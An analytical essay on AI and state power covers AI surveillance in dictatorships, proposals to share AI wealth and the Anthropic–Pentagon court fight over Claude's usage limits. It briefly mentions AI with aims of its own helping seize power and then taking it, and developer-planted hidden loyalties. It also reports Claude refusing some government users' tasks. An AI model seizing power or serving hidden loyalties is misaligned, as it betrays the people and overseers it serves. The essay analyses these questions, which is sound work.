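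Even rare mistakes would cause problems for the ruler. If the model wrongly flagged one innocent person in a thousand each day, it would produce about 16,400 false alarms daily. If the country had 1,000 real conspirators and the model caught them all, about 94 per cent of the people it flagged would still be innocent. The police would need staff to identify the real conspirators, or would have to arrest people more or less at random. A brutal ruler might accept random arrests, but people who expect punishment whatever they do have less reason to keep quiet.

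Besides listening, Stasi officers secretly broke into homes, intimidated dissidents and ran criminal investigations. They also got people removed from their jobs and used covert tricks to demoralise them. Jedlitschka argues that the Stasi's power rested largely on a myth that it was everywhere, which frightened people who couldn't tell whether they were being watched. An AI model that read everything might make that fear more reasonable, but it could not physically search people's homes.

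Information did not save the East German regime either. The Stasi's central card file covered six million people, including about a million West Germans. The government knew who many of its opponents were, but by the autumn of 1989 it could not rely on anyone to shoot them. In Leipzig on 9 October, about 70,000 people marched past thousands of police and soldiers, and local leaders decided not to use force. Soviet troops stayed in their barracks. Hundreds of thousands of protesters brought down the government that autumn, and the Stasi was gone within four months.

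### Facial recognition and protest in China

The best evidence on AI surveillance in a dictatorship comes from China, where the state publishes many of its purchases. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) examined almost three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 and matched them with 7,837 companies that make facial-recognition software. In one contract, a police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system to cover at least 30 million people. The paper also used news reports to count 9,267 protests, threats and political demands between 2014 and 2020.

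Beraja and colleagues found that local police bought more facial recognition in the three months after unrest. An increase of one standard deviation in unrest was associated with an increase of 0.2 standard deviations in purchases (a standard deviation measures how much something usually varies). Something else, such as an economic boom, could have caused both. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis using only unrest they could predict from the weather, since a thunderstorm can keep protesters at home but has no obvious connection with police plans to buy software. The effect was then larger, between 0.35 and 0.38 standard deviations.

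Finding out whether the technology works is harder, because police buy most of it where they expect trouble. A simple comparison might therefore make facial recognition seem to cause protests. The researchers instead compared how much unrest increased when the weather favoured it in places that had already bought different amounts of the technology. Where the police's stock of facial-recognition AI was one standard deviation larger, the increase was about a quarter smaller. Where police had bought both AI and high-resolution cameras, the increase was smaller by half or more. Cameras alone made no clear difference, which suggests that the software mattered.

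AI that other public bodies bought, such as hospitals and schools, had no clear effect either, which makes it less likely that the places with more police AI were simply better governed. The evidence is only moderately strong. In the version with the fewest controls, the main result narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance, though it meets the threshold when the researchers allow for local population, income and government revenue together. Unlike the weather, the earlier purchases of AI were also within people's control. Beraja and colleagues also say they do not think China's stability depends mainly on AI.

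Their findings on police jobs are the most relevant to the manpower limit. A year after a police department bought AI, it was hiring fewer officers, and more of its recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. The technology saves labour, but the police still needed people to interpret its output and make arrests. The drop in hiring also does not mean that the force shrank.

The AI industry also gained from this. *AI-tocracy* is the source of the rise of nearly half in software output that Grey and Segerie cite. It also found that companies became about three times as likely to start exporting after a contract that followed unrest. Other dictators can therefore buy some of these tools instead of developing them.

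In *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (2021), the political scientist Xu Xu reasoned that a dictator who cannot tell opponents from loyal citizens has to keep everyone fairly content, for example with public services. If surveillance identifies the opponents, he can arrest them and spend less on everyone else. Chinese counties adopted digital surveillance systems at different times, so Xu compared how each county changed after adoption with how others changed over the same period. Local governments with the systems spent more on public security, arrested more political activists and provided fewer public goods.

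These systems were older than today's AI, and counties may have adopted them early for reasons that also affected their budgets. But Xu's result fits the argument that Gulf rulers pay for welfare partly because they fear revolt. It also suggests that cheaper surveillance need not shrink the security budget, because a ruler who can find his opponents easily may decide that repression is worth spending more on.

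Newer AI can read text in addition to recognising faces, and some officials seem eager to use it. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that it had banned a user, apparently with links to a Chinese government body, who had asked ChatGPT to help plan a system for tracking the movements of Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority, by comparing travel bookings with police records. The request shows that somebody wanted such a system, but it isn't evidence that the system would have worked.

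### Dictators who believe their own data

Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace argue in *Spirals of Delusion* (2022) that AI could make dictators worse at governing. They say democratic leaders learn from elections, a free press and open debate when a policy has failed, while dictators suppress much of this information. If citizens hide their opinions and officials report false successes, an AI system that learns from this data may repeat the falsehoods with an appearance of scientific precision, and the ruler may act on them. His actions then produce more distorted data. The political scientist Eddie Yang similarly argues in *The Digital Dictator's Dilemma* that the more a government represses people, the less a model can learn from what they are willing to write.

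China's great famine supports part of this argument, since Mao set grain quotas from old and unreliable harvest reports. But AI could have helped, because software that estimates crops from satellite images does not depend on frightened local officials. Mao's dismissal of Peng Dehuai suggests that better information might not have been enough. AI can more easily give a ruler accurate information about harvests, which he can check, than about loyalty, which people have strong reasons to fake.

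A deluded dictator can still keep power, as Stalin and Mao did until they died. Farrell, Newman and Wallace give good reasons to expect more disastrous policies, but the people who suffer from them may be unable to remove him.

Unreliable AI is a more direct threat to the ruler. An AI guard that never questions orders is useful to him only if it obeys him and not someone else, and he would have to worry about foreign hackers and about hidden loyalties that the developer had planted. Davidson and colleagues add that AI with aims of its own might help someone seize power and then seize it from him. Rulers who understood these risks would keep human troops for longer. They might instead rely on AI despite the risks, as Roman emperors relied on the Praetorian Guard, bodyguards who murdered several of them.

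### Citizens who watch the state

Ordinary people can use AI too. During the 2020 protests against Belarus's dictator, Alexander Lukashenko, masked riot police beat demonstrators. Andrew Maximov, a Belarusian software developer living in Los Angeles, released a video of a program that he said could identify officers from the visible part of their faces. In Brazil, volunteers built software that searches the expense claims of members of Congress for suspicious payments and publishes what it finds.

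These tools reduce a state's advantage in information, but they work best where somebody can act on what citizens discover. Brazilian politicians have to face voters and prosecutors, whereas Lukashenko's police faced neither, and he was still in power years later. Publishing officers' names might make some of them hesitate, since their neighbours could recognise them, but it would not deter robots doing the same job.

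### The technicians who remain

An automated state would still need people to build data centres, repair machines, supply electricity and update software. Some of them would know enough about the state's secrets to leak damaging information. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, acted almost alone in giving journalists thousands of secret documents about the agency's mass surveillance. A country that imports its chips would also depend on foreign engineers and governments.

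Technicians can also refuse. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against a contract to help the Pentagon analyse drone footage with AI, and the company let the contract expire. But other companies continued the work, and in 2025 Google dropped its promise not to develop AI for weapons. As with General Xu in Beijing, the refusal hardly hindered the government once it could turn to someone else.

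If AI could eventually do most of the technicians' work too, a ruler might need so few of them that he could buy their loyalty. By Bueno de Mesquita's reasoning, the ruler could afford to make such a small group very rich, and he could watch a thousand engineers much more closely than an army.

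## Plans to share AI wealth and who would control it

A ruler who depends on only a thousand engineers has little reason to share AI wealth with anyone else. In 2026, American politicians and AI companies proposed several plans to share it while voters still have political power. Most would give the public a stake in AI companies, on the theory that most people may no longer get a decent share of what the economy produces through wages.

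### The case for taxing capital

The economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel set out the theory in *Capital in the 22nd Century*. They start from the French economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 argument that inequality keeps growing unless governments redistribute wealth or wars destroy it, because the rich save more than the poor and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past. Capital needed workers to use it, so as owners accumulated more, each extra piece earned less and workers earned more. Owners' share of national income in rich countries has stayed between 20 and 40 per cent.

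If robots can hold the hammers, this correction stops. Owners could keep adding machines without running short of workers, and would eventually receive nearly all income. Ownership is also much less equal than pay. Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and, by Trammell and Patel's estimate, well over 0.9 for shares in public companies. In 2022, 42 per cent of Americans owned no shares.

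The gap could then keep widening. Suppose, using invented numbers, that two families live entirely on their investments and one has ten times as much wealth as the other. The richer family earns 8 per cent a year and saves nine-tenths of it, so its wealth grows by 7.2 per cent. The poorer family earns 6 per cent and saves half, so its wealth grows by 3 per cent. After 50 years the richer family has 74 times as much. A one-time tax of half its wealth would return the ratio to its level about 17 years earlier, while an annual tax of about 4 per cent of its wealth would keep the ratio from growing.

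Trammell and Patel therefore call a steep worldwide tax on capital essentially the only way to keep inequality from becoming extreme. They would tax large inheritances most heavily, because about half of what people leave behind is money they did not live long enough to spend, and a tax on that money does less to discourage saving. They accept that taxing capital would slow growth more than it does today, because growth in a fully automated economy would come from saving.

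Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, examines the claims that labour's share of income will fall to zero and that a global capital tax would then be the only remedy. He notes that the argument mixes several questions, including how easily machines can replace workers and who actually pays a tax. While employers still need people, a tax that discourages investment leaves workers with fewer machines and lower wages, so workers pay part of it. Once nobody earns a wage, workers can no longer pay the tax through lower wages. A heavy capital tax is therefore easier to justify after full automation than before it, and nobody knows whether full automation will come. Trammell and Patel agree that wages might take a larger share of income than they do now if people remained essential for some important services.

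Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, complains that economic arguments about AI often leave key assumptions unstated, and that some of these are false or absurd. Plans to share AI wealth assume that tax collectors will still answer to voters whose work has no value. Trammell and Patel defend this assumption by suggesting that people may keep a say in government, even if nobody needs them, because they could do damage, for example with biological weapons that AI helped them make. This would be a poor foundation for democracy, since any surveillance good enough to prevent such attacks would also remove people's bargaining power.

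Economists also disagree about whether to take wealth once or tax it every year. In *Capital Taxation in the Middle of History*, Hemel (2024) explains that under standard theory, the best tax on capital is zero before anyone has saved, because any tax would discourage saving, but 100 per cent after everyone has saved, because it can no longer change their decisions. A real government is always somewhere between these two cases, since owners whose wealth is taken once will wonder when it will be taken again.

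### Sanders's bill

On 18 June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill that would take half the shares of the largest American AI companies. He valued those shares at $7 trillion in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. According to his summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, the bill would apply to any company that takes in at least $200 million a year from AI services, data centres, computing infrastructure or advanced robotics.

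Sanders calls this a one-time tax, but each new AI company would have to pay it on reaching $200 million in receipts. Its founders and investors would know from the start that they would lose half, so the tax would influence future decisions as well as taking the results of past ones. A company at $199 million would have a very strong reason not to grow.

Companies that also do other business, such as Google and Amazon, would have 90 days to separate it from their AI work. This deadline looks unrealistic, since AT&T had about two years to break itself up after settling with the government. Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity* reports that a company that failed to hand over its shares would owe a $1 million penalty on top of them, but that sum is trivial for companies of this size.

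The shares would go into a fund at the Treasury, run by an Independent Commission for Democratic AI. The president would nominate its seven members from a list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. No more than four could belong to the same party. The commission would have a chair, a vice chair and one member each for labour, privacy, public safety, AI safety and experience of managing large funds. *An End to AI Competition*, from the American Action Forum, a think tank that opposes the bill, notes that the commission would exercise all the voting rights attached to the shares.

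Four commissioners would form a majority and could decide how to vote half the shares in every large American AI company, including companies that now compete with one another. They could block decisions that hurt the public, as Sanders wants, but they would also have more influence over the whole industry than anyone has today. The summary contains no rule on when a president may dismiss a commissioner. In 2025 President Trump dismissed the two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission without claiming they had done anything wrong, and the Supreme Court let one of the dismissals take effect while the commissioner challenged it.

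The fund would pay out 5 per cent of its value each year. If it held $7 trillion, that would be $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 for each of about 342 million Americans. Direct payments would be smaller if the government spent some of the money on health care, education or housing, which the bill also allows.

Many AI companies spend their cash on computing power instead of paying dividends, so the fund would probably have to sell shares to raise the money. Each year it would need to sell about three times as much as Anthropic raised in its November 2026 share sale, which *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) puts at nearly $120 billion. If the fund sold 5 per cent of its holdings each year, its half of the industry would shrink to less than a quarter in 14 years. The fund would lose voting power even if rising share prices kept up its value.

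According to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026), the bill is unlikely to become law under a Republican Congress, though the general idea of sharing AI profits has supporters in both parties and in the industry. If Congress does not pass the bill before the new members take their seats on 3 January 2027, it lapses, and Sanders will have to reintroduce it. The new Democratic majorities might be more receptive, but Trump could veto it.

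### Smaller stakes by agreement

OpenAI's April 2026 policy paper, *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, also suggests a public fund, which would give every citizen a stake in the growth AI brings, including people who own no investments. On its page about the paper, OpenAI describes the ideas as "intentionally early and exploratory".

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later proposed giving 5 per cent of the company to an American sovereign wealth fund, according to a Financial Times report summarised in dpa-AFX's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Proposes 5% Equity Stake* (2026). Black Engineer's *America's New AI and Quantum Tech Strategy* reports that the stake would be worth about $43 billion at the company's valuation of $852 billion. Paying out 5 per cent of that annually would give each American about $6 a year.

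Other large developers might also contribute 5 per cent, though it is unclear whether any would agree. If companies together worth $16 trillion did so, the fund would own $800 billion and could pay out $40 billion a year, or about $120 per American. That might cover a couple of weeks' groceries for one person, but it would not replace a lost wage.

Trump has also shown interest in a stake. He said the public could "essentially become a partner" in OpenAI, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and the Trump administration are negotiating a government stake*. The article reported in June that the talks had gone on for over a year without settling any terms. In February 2025, Trump had ordered officials to plan a sovereign wealth fund, for reasons unrelated to AI. His administration has since taken shares in Intel and other companies one at a time. Leddy reports that Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute,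 a libertarian think tank, said no formal fund exists and an executive order cannot create one. In October 2026, *Silicon Valley Socialism* (Cameron, 2026) still described government stakes in AI companies as an idea in circulation.

### Anthropic's pledge

Of these plans, only Anthropic's is known to have transferred any shares. The company announced in *Investing in the public benefit* (18 October 2026) that it would commit 5 per cent of its shares to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund if stockholders approved. Its board may add 2 percentage points for every 50 per cent rise in the company's value. UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* reported after the flotation that the fund had received nearly 850 million shares, worth about $80 billion, and that the stake could next increase at a share price of $124.50.

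The fund might give money to charities or make "direct distributions to specific populations", such as workers whose jobs AI has disrupted, but nobody would have a right to a payment. Five per cent of $80 billion would be $4 billion a year, or about $12 for each American.

Anthropic is the fund's sole owner. Delaware law generally bars a company from voting its own shares through a business it controls, so the pledge probably takes no votes from the founders and gives none to the public. Anthropic could presumably change the fund's purpose or close it, unless it adopts rules that prevent this. Qazinform's *Anthropic pledges shares for public good* reports that the company promised in October to publish details of the fund's governance within months.

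The New Indian Express' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* reports that Anthropic says it has set aside roughly 20 per cent of its shares for the public good, counting donations by its founders and employees. Much of this money will go to causes that the donors choose. Interviews cited by UA.News suggest that a large part will go to AI safety research and groups connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good per dollar. These may be excellent causes, but other people have no say in choosing them.

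| Plan | What it takes | Who holds it | Who votes the shares | Who receives the money | How it could end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders's bill | Half of every large AI company | A Treasury fund | Seven commissioners | Americans, in cash or services | A new law |
| OpenAI's fund and Altman's 5% | 5% of OpenAI, perhaps of others | A national fund | Undecided | American citizens | Undecided |
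| Trump's government stakes | Whatever a company agrees to give | The federal government | Depends on the deal | Undecided | The government sells |
| Anthropic's pledge | 5% of Anthropic, possibly more | A company Anthropic owns | Probably nobody | Charities or groups Anthropic picks | Probably a decision by Anthropic |

### Norway's limits on its own fund

Sanders points to Norway and Alaska as proof that public funds work. Norway's fund, worth about $2 trillion, has rules that keep it from controlling companies. It may not own more than 10 per cent of the voting shares in any company, and it invests only outside Norway. The central bank manages it under instructions from the finance ministry and publishes how it will vote five days before each shareholders' meeting. Parliament decides each year how much of the fund to spend through the budget, under a guideline of about 3 per cent of its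 value, and Norwegians receive no cheques.

These rules suit a country that stayed a democracy as it grew rich from oil, but they rest mainly on political agreement, and a parliamentary majority could change them. In November 2025 parliament suspended the ethical rules under which the fund excludes certain companies, so that a committee could review them. The finance minister, Jens Stoltenberg, had warned that the rules might force the fund to sell its shares in the largest American technology companies. The fund held only tiny stakes in these companies, but they made it so much money that it found it hard to apply its principles to them.

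An American AI fund could copy the 10 per cent limit but not the rule about investing abroad, because most of the leading companies are American. If the half share in Sanders's plan is worth $7 trillion, a tenth of the same companies is worth $1.4 trillion, and a 5 per cent payout would give each American about $205 instead of $1,000.

DeHaven objects that Norway and Alaska are poor precedents because both financed their funds from resources the government already owned or controlled. He is right that the method differs. Taking shares from private owners requires more coercion than saving oil revenue, though much less than communist confiscation of land and grain. But the rules on who votes the shares and who receives the money could still be the same as in Norway or Alaska.

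### Alaska's shrinking dividend

Alaska's experience is less reassuring because its constitution doesn't protect the dividend that the state pays residents from its oil wealth. In 1976 voters amended the constitution to put at least a quarter of the state's oil royalties into a Permanent Fund, whose principal the legislature may not spend. Since 1982 the state has paid an equal dividend from the fund's earnings to nearly every resident, including children.

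In 2016, after low oil prices had caused a large budget deficit, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money for the dividend. Each Alaskan received $1,022 instead of roughly $2,050. A state senator and two former legislators sued, and in 2017 the Alaska Supreme Court ruled that the legislature had to approve the dividend every year and that the governor could veto it, like any other spending. Mike Dunleavy won the next election for governor after promising to restore the full payment, but legislators mostly refused, because Alaska has no income tax and the fund now also pays for schools, roads and police.

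The 2025 dividend was $1,000. The formula in state law, which legislators no longer follow, would have paid more than $3,500. The dividends totaled less than $700 million, under a fifth of the roughly $3.8 billion the fund provided to the state budget that year. If Congress divided the income of Sanders's fund the same way, each American would receive less than $200.

Elections therefore did not protect the dividend from voters' other priorities. Cutting it was not oppression, and Alaskans may reasonably prefer to spend the money on schools. But a cut of $1,000 hurts a poor family far more than a rich one, and it would be a disaster for people with no wages who lived on the payment.

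### Income without votes

Alaskans receive money from their fund, but trustees appointed by the governor decide what it owns. Companies also deliberately give income and control to different people. Zinner reports that Amazon owns 14.6 per cent of Anthropic and Google 13.4 per cent, in a class of shares that have a claim on profits but no vote on general matters. The founders' special share carries a majority of the general vote but no claim on profits.

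Because of this structure, a government could own half of Anthropic without controlling it. If it took half of the ordinary shares, it would have only about a quarter of the general vote. The founders could outvote it, and Anthropic's trust would still choose most of the directors. Sanders's bill would take each kind of share in proportion, but it is unclear how a government would take half of a single share. A law that gave the commission real power would probably have to override the company's charter.

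The US government has taken a financial stake in one company and some control over another. In August 2025 it took about 10 per cent of Intel, without a seat on the board, and agreed to vote with Intel's directors on most matters. Two months earlier it had received a "golden share" in US Steel as a condition of the company's sale to Japan's Nippon Steel. The share pays the government nothing, but it allows the president to veto certain decisions, including some plant closures.

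The 21 per cent federal tax on corporate profits also gives the government income without votes, much like a 21 per cent non-voting stake, although it raises little from companies that report little profit, and Congress can change the rate. Voters who mainly want money could ask for higher taxes or non-voting shares, but those who mainly want to stop dangerous decisions need a veto or a law, neither of which would require the government to own shares.

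Trammell and Patel see a danger in sharing only the income. They note that a flat tax on all consumption, paid back equally to everyone, would not discourage saving, but ownership would still become completely concentrated. If the public is to have only income, they write, the state might as well take all the capital and share the returns. They would rather spread the capital itself to keep power dispersed. Dividing Sanders's $7 trillion of shares equally would give each American about $20,000 in voting shares.

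Russia tried something similar between 1992 and 1994, when it gave every citizen a voucher to exchange for shares in state companies. Many people were desperate for cash during high inflation and sold their vouchers cheaply. Others lost theirs in investment funds that collapsed. Within a few years, a small group of businessmen owned much of the country's most valuable industry. Trammell and Patel suggest that a government might have to limit how fast people can spend their capital. That would keep ownership spread out, but officials would have to control what people do with their own property.

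### A government that owns what it regulates

Public ownership also gives the state a reason to protect the companies. Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, warns that Sanders's plan would give the government an incentive to make sure the companies never fail. The Decoder compares this with the 2008 financial crisis, when governments rescued banks they thought too big to fail. The bill would bar the fund from spending its money on bailouts, but Congress could pay for them with other money.

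Sanders says that if the companies lose value, they would bear the losses and not the government. The government would not have paid for its shares, but payments to the public would fall with the share prices, and voters would notice. If a strict safety rule reduced the value of AI companies by 20 per cent, it would eventually cost each American about $200 a year. The bill calculates payments from the fund's average value, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50, and this would delay the cut. But a household with no other income would still have a strong reason to oppose the rule. The commission would face the same conflict, because the bill would require it to promote both public safety and financial solvency.

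Some evidence suggests that governments regulate public owners less strictly. David Konisky and Manuel Teodoro's *When Governments Regulate Governments* (2016) compared public and private power plants, hospitals and water utilities in the United States. The public ones broke environmental laws more often and were less likely to be penalized. Most of their owners were cities or other local bodies, not the national government. A Treasury fund would be closer to the regulators, so the conflict of interest might be worse.

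AI companies may welcome such a conflict of interest. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that OpenAI and Anthropic may want insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their struggle to make a profit. A 5 per cent stake would be a low price for that insurance. It would give members of the public a few dollars each and give the president a reason to want the company to succeed. Making the shares non-voting would not remove that motive, because it comes from the income.

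### Owners who move abroad

Investors can avoid a national tax by putting their money elsewhere. Trammell and Patel give the example of someone with equal amounts of capital in two countries, one of which raises its tax. If he earns 5 per cent a year and puts all new investment in the low-tax country, he will have twice as much capital there as in the high-tax country after around a decade. If automation raised his returns to 100 per cent, this would take a year at most. Robot factories would not need a skilled local workforce, so they could go almost anywhere.

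Sanders's bill would still tax a company that moved its headquarters abroad if its managers stayed in the United States or most of its shareholders remained the same. This would make it hard for existing companies to escape the tax, but it would do much less about a researcher who leaves to start a new company in London or Abu Dhabi. Taxing land and minerals would avoid this problem because nobody can move them, but they account for only about 5 per cent of the world's income.

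Trammell and Patel conclude that governments would have to tax capital together, and they are not very hopeful that this will happen. A country that refused to join could attract so much capital that it outgrew the others and no longer feared their sanctions. The recent record of tax cooperation is mixed. In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed that large multinational companies should pay at least 15 per cent tax on their profits wherever they operate. In 2025, after Congress threatened to retaliate, the other members of the G7 group of rich democracies agreed to exempt American companies, which include most of the leading AI developers, from key parts of the system.

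### People outside the United States

A fund that pays only Americans would give nothing to about 96 per cent of the world's people. Sanders justifies his bill by saying that AI rests on the collective knowledge of humanity, and companies did train their models on the work of people everywhere. By that reasoning, the money should go to everyone. Divided among about 8.2 billion people, $350 billion would be $43 each, still a substantial sum for the poorest families.

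Foreigners may also need the money more. Poor countries have grown faster than rich ones on average for about 75 years, mainly because imported machines and techniques made their workers much more productive. Trammell and Patel expect this catch-up to stop if machines can run without workers. Incomes would then depend on how much capital each country already had, and poor countries have very little. Trammell and Patel say redistribution between countries would be even more valuable then than it is today, but also more utopian.

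Elected governments have little reason to pay people who cannot vote for them. The United States closed its main foreign aid agency, USAID, in 2025, although aid was only about 1 per cent of federal spending. Anthropic has not limited its fund to Americans, so it could pay people in Kenya or Bangladesh whose jobs AI had replaced. They would depend on the directors of an American company, whom they could not vote out either.

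## Whether courts and legislatures can limit the state's own use of AI

The most important court fight so far over a government's own use of AI also arose from limits set by unelected directors. Anthropic refused to let the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, use its Claude models for two purposes. In early 2026 the department responded by declaring the company a risk to national security. Two courts have issued conflicting rulings on that response.

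### The two uses Anthropic refused

American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic let them use it for foreign intelligence and offensive hacking, but its terms barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system chooses and attacks targets by itself. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked for a new clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

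Anthropic had a different reason for each restriction. It thought Claude was not reliable enough to decide whom to kill, though that might change as the models improve. It also thought AI made possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and better models would make that problem worse.

The Pentagon held that a supplier may not dictate how the armed forces fight within the law. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, told Anthropic in February that its concerns were understandable but that no vendor would ever have a veto over his department. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, later declared in court that Anthropic's leaders had expected officials to call them in real time if they needed an exception. An officer under attack has little time to wait for a company's answer. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank that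 supported the government in court, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But it argues that a company cannot become part of military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations", because voters can hold officials, but not a supplier, accountable for a war.

This is a strong argument about who should make the rules. Anthropic's terms protected Americans from their government, but the company wrote the terms and could change them. The argument is weaker if the law leaves Americans unprotected, because "all lawful uses" then includes almost anything.

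On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the clause. If it refused, he would either bar the company from defence work or use the Defense Production Act, a law for directing essential industries, to make it supply Claude without limits. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no company working with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

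### The two laws behind the designations

A supply-chain risk designation bars a supplier's products from specified government contracts. Hegseth issued two in early March, under different laws. Both laws require him to find that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, but they define the risk in different words.

| | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
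|---|---|---|
| Dates from | 2010 | 2018 |
| Who might cause harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| How | Sabotage, adding unwanted functions maliciously, or otherwise subverting a system | Sabotage, adding unwanted functions maliciously, extracting data, or otherwise manipulating a product |
| Who heard Anthropic's challenge | A district court in California | The federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit |
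| Result so far | Struck down | Upheld, 2–1 |

Congress passed the older law because it worried that a global technology industry had left military computers open to attack. Challenges under the newer law go straight to the D.C. Circuit, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. It filed both cases on 9 March, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, and told the D.C. Circuit that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars.

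### Judge Lin's ruling

On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for criticising it in public, and the Fifth Amendment by giving the company no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Hegseth had violated the older law, because nothing suggested that Anthropic was an adversary planning sabotage.

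The government's only justification was a four-page memo in which Michael warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic showed that it cannot change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it, and the government did not rebut this. Michael had also cited the company's "increasingly hostile" conduct in the press as one reason the risk it posed had grown.

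Officials did not act as if they feared sabotage either. Days before the designation, Hegseth talked about forcing Anthropic to supply Claude. The day after it, Michael emailed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the two sides were "very close" to agreeing on a contract.

Lin's ruling has limits. Mondaq reports that she rejected as unproven Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers. MeriTalk reports that she set aside final orders by eight other agencies to drop Anthropic, but did not require anyone to buy from it. Michael had said in June that the Pentagon was about two-thirds of the way through its move to rival systems, including OpenAI's and Google's.

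The ruling therefore does little to protect the public from surveillance, although it does protect a company from punishment. If one supplier refuses a use, officials can turn to another that accepts it. Hegseth had told Anthropic that his other vendors had never raised such concerns.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

The D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. Both were Trump appointees. They reasoned that Anthropic manipulates how Claude works by training it to refuse some tasks, and that a supplier's motive for doing so does not matter under the 2018 law. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas as having no reason to doubt that the company acted with "noble intentions".

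In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the majority noted that Claude had more than once refused tasks from government users. The two sides had also disagreed over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation, which press reports identified as the January capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro. The majority thought officials could reasonably fear that a system they depended on would fail in combat.

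The judges also rejected Anthropic's other arguments. According to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, they accepted that Hegseth could prefer a clean break to a slow review of each use, and they doubted that the label had done much harm, since Anthropic's reported value had risen above $900 billion. They held that the need to act quickly justified hearing the company's side only afterwards. They rejected the free speech claim because they found that the Pentagon had acted over Anthropic's refusal of a contract term, not over its opinions.

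Both courts could be right about the law they applied, because "an adversary" suggests hostility and "any person" does not. But they disagreed on whether the government was punishing speech, and Lin's answer is more convincing. The failed negotiation was surely part of the government's motive, but the official memo lists statements to the press as a growing risk, so it is hard to say that speech played no part.

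The majority's evidence about Claude was also weak. The government relied most on refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic helped fix the problem. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could tamper with the military version after delivery. Still, the majority had a point even without tampering, because training determines what a model will refuse and nobody can fully predict a refusal in advance.

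Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, a George H. W. Bush appointee, dissented. She argued that "otherwise manipulate" must mean something deceptive or subversive because the list it appears in begins with sabotage and malicious functions. She wrote that under the majority's reading, a contractor must agree to the secretary's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat" (quoted in MeriTalk, *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*). Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, adds that the legislative history supports a narrower reading than the dictionary meaning the majority relied on.

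The National Law Review article shows that the majority's reading could extend even to a normal business practice. A software company that can cut off customers who do not pay could "deny" the government access, so it might count as a supply-chain risk. An AI company that wants to limit what officials do with its models has to write the limits into a contract or train them into the model, and after this ruling the Pentagon can exclude it for either.

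On 13 October Anthropic asked all the court's judges to rehear the case. In its petition, Anthropic warned that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Foretek (2026) reported that the government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad importance. There was no public sign of a decision by early December.

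Such requests rarely succeed. Morse (2026) thinks this one probably will, because the D.C. Circuit has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). But on 2 December the full court declined to revisit a ruling that let the administration expand fast-track deportations (Lotshaw, 2026, *DC Circ. Won't Rehear Expedited Removal Case*). Four judges said new government disclosures had made the facts of that case out of date, so the refusal is weak evidence about Anthropic's chances.

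Both courts considered only how the government may treat a supplier. They did not decide whether the surveillance would be legal, the question that matters most to citizens.

### Data the government can buy

The Fourth Amendment protects Americans against unreasonable searches, and in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) the Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant to get a week or more of a person's location records from a phone company. But many apps also collect location data, which data brokers sell to anyone. US agencies have taken the view that *Carpenter* doesn't apply to data they buy. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in 2021 that it bought phone location data, including data from Americans' phones, without warrants. In January 2024 a senator published letters in which the National Security Agency acknowledged buying records of Americans' internet use.

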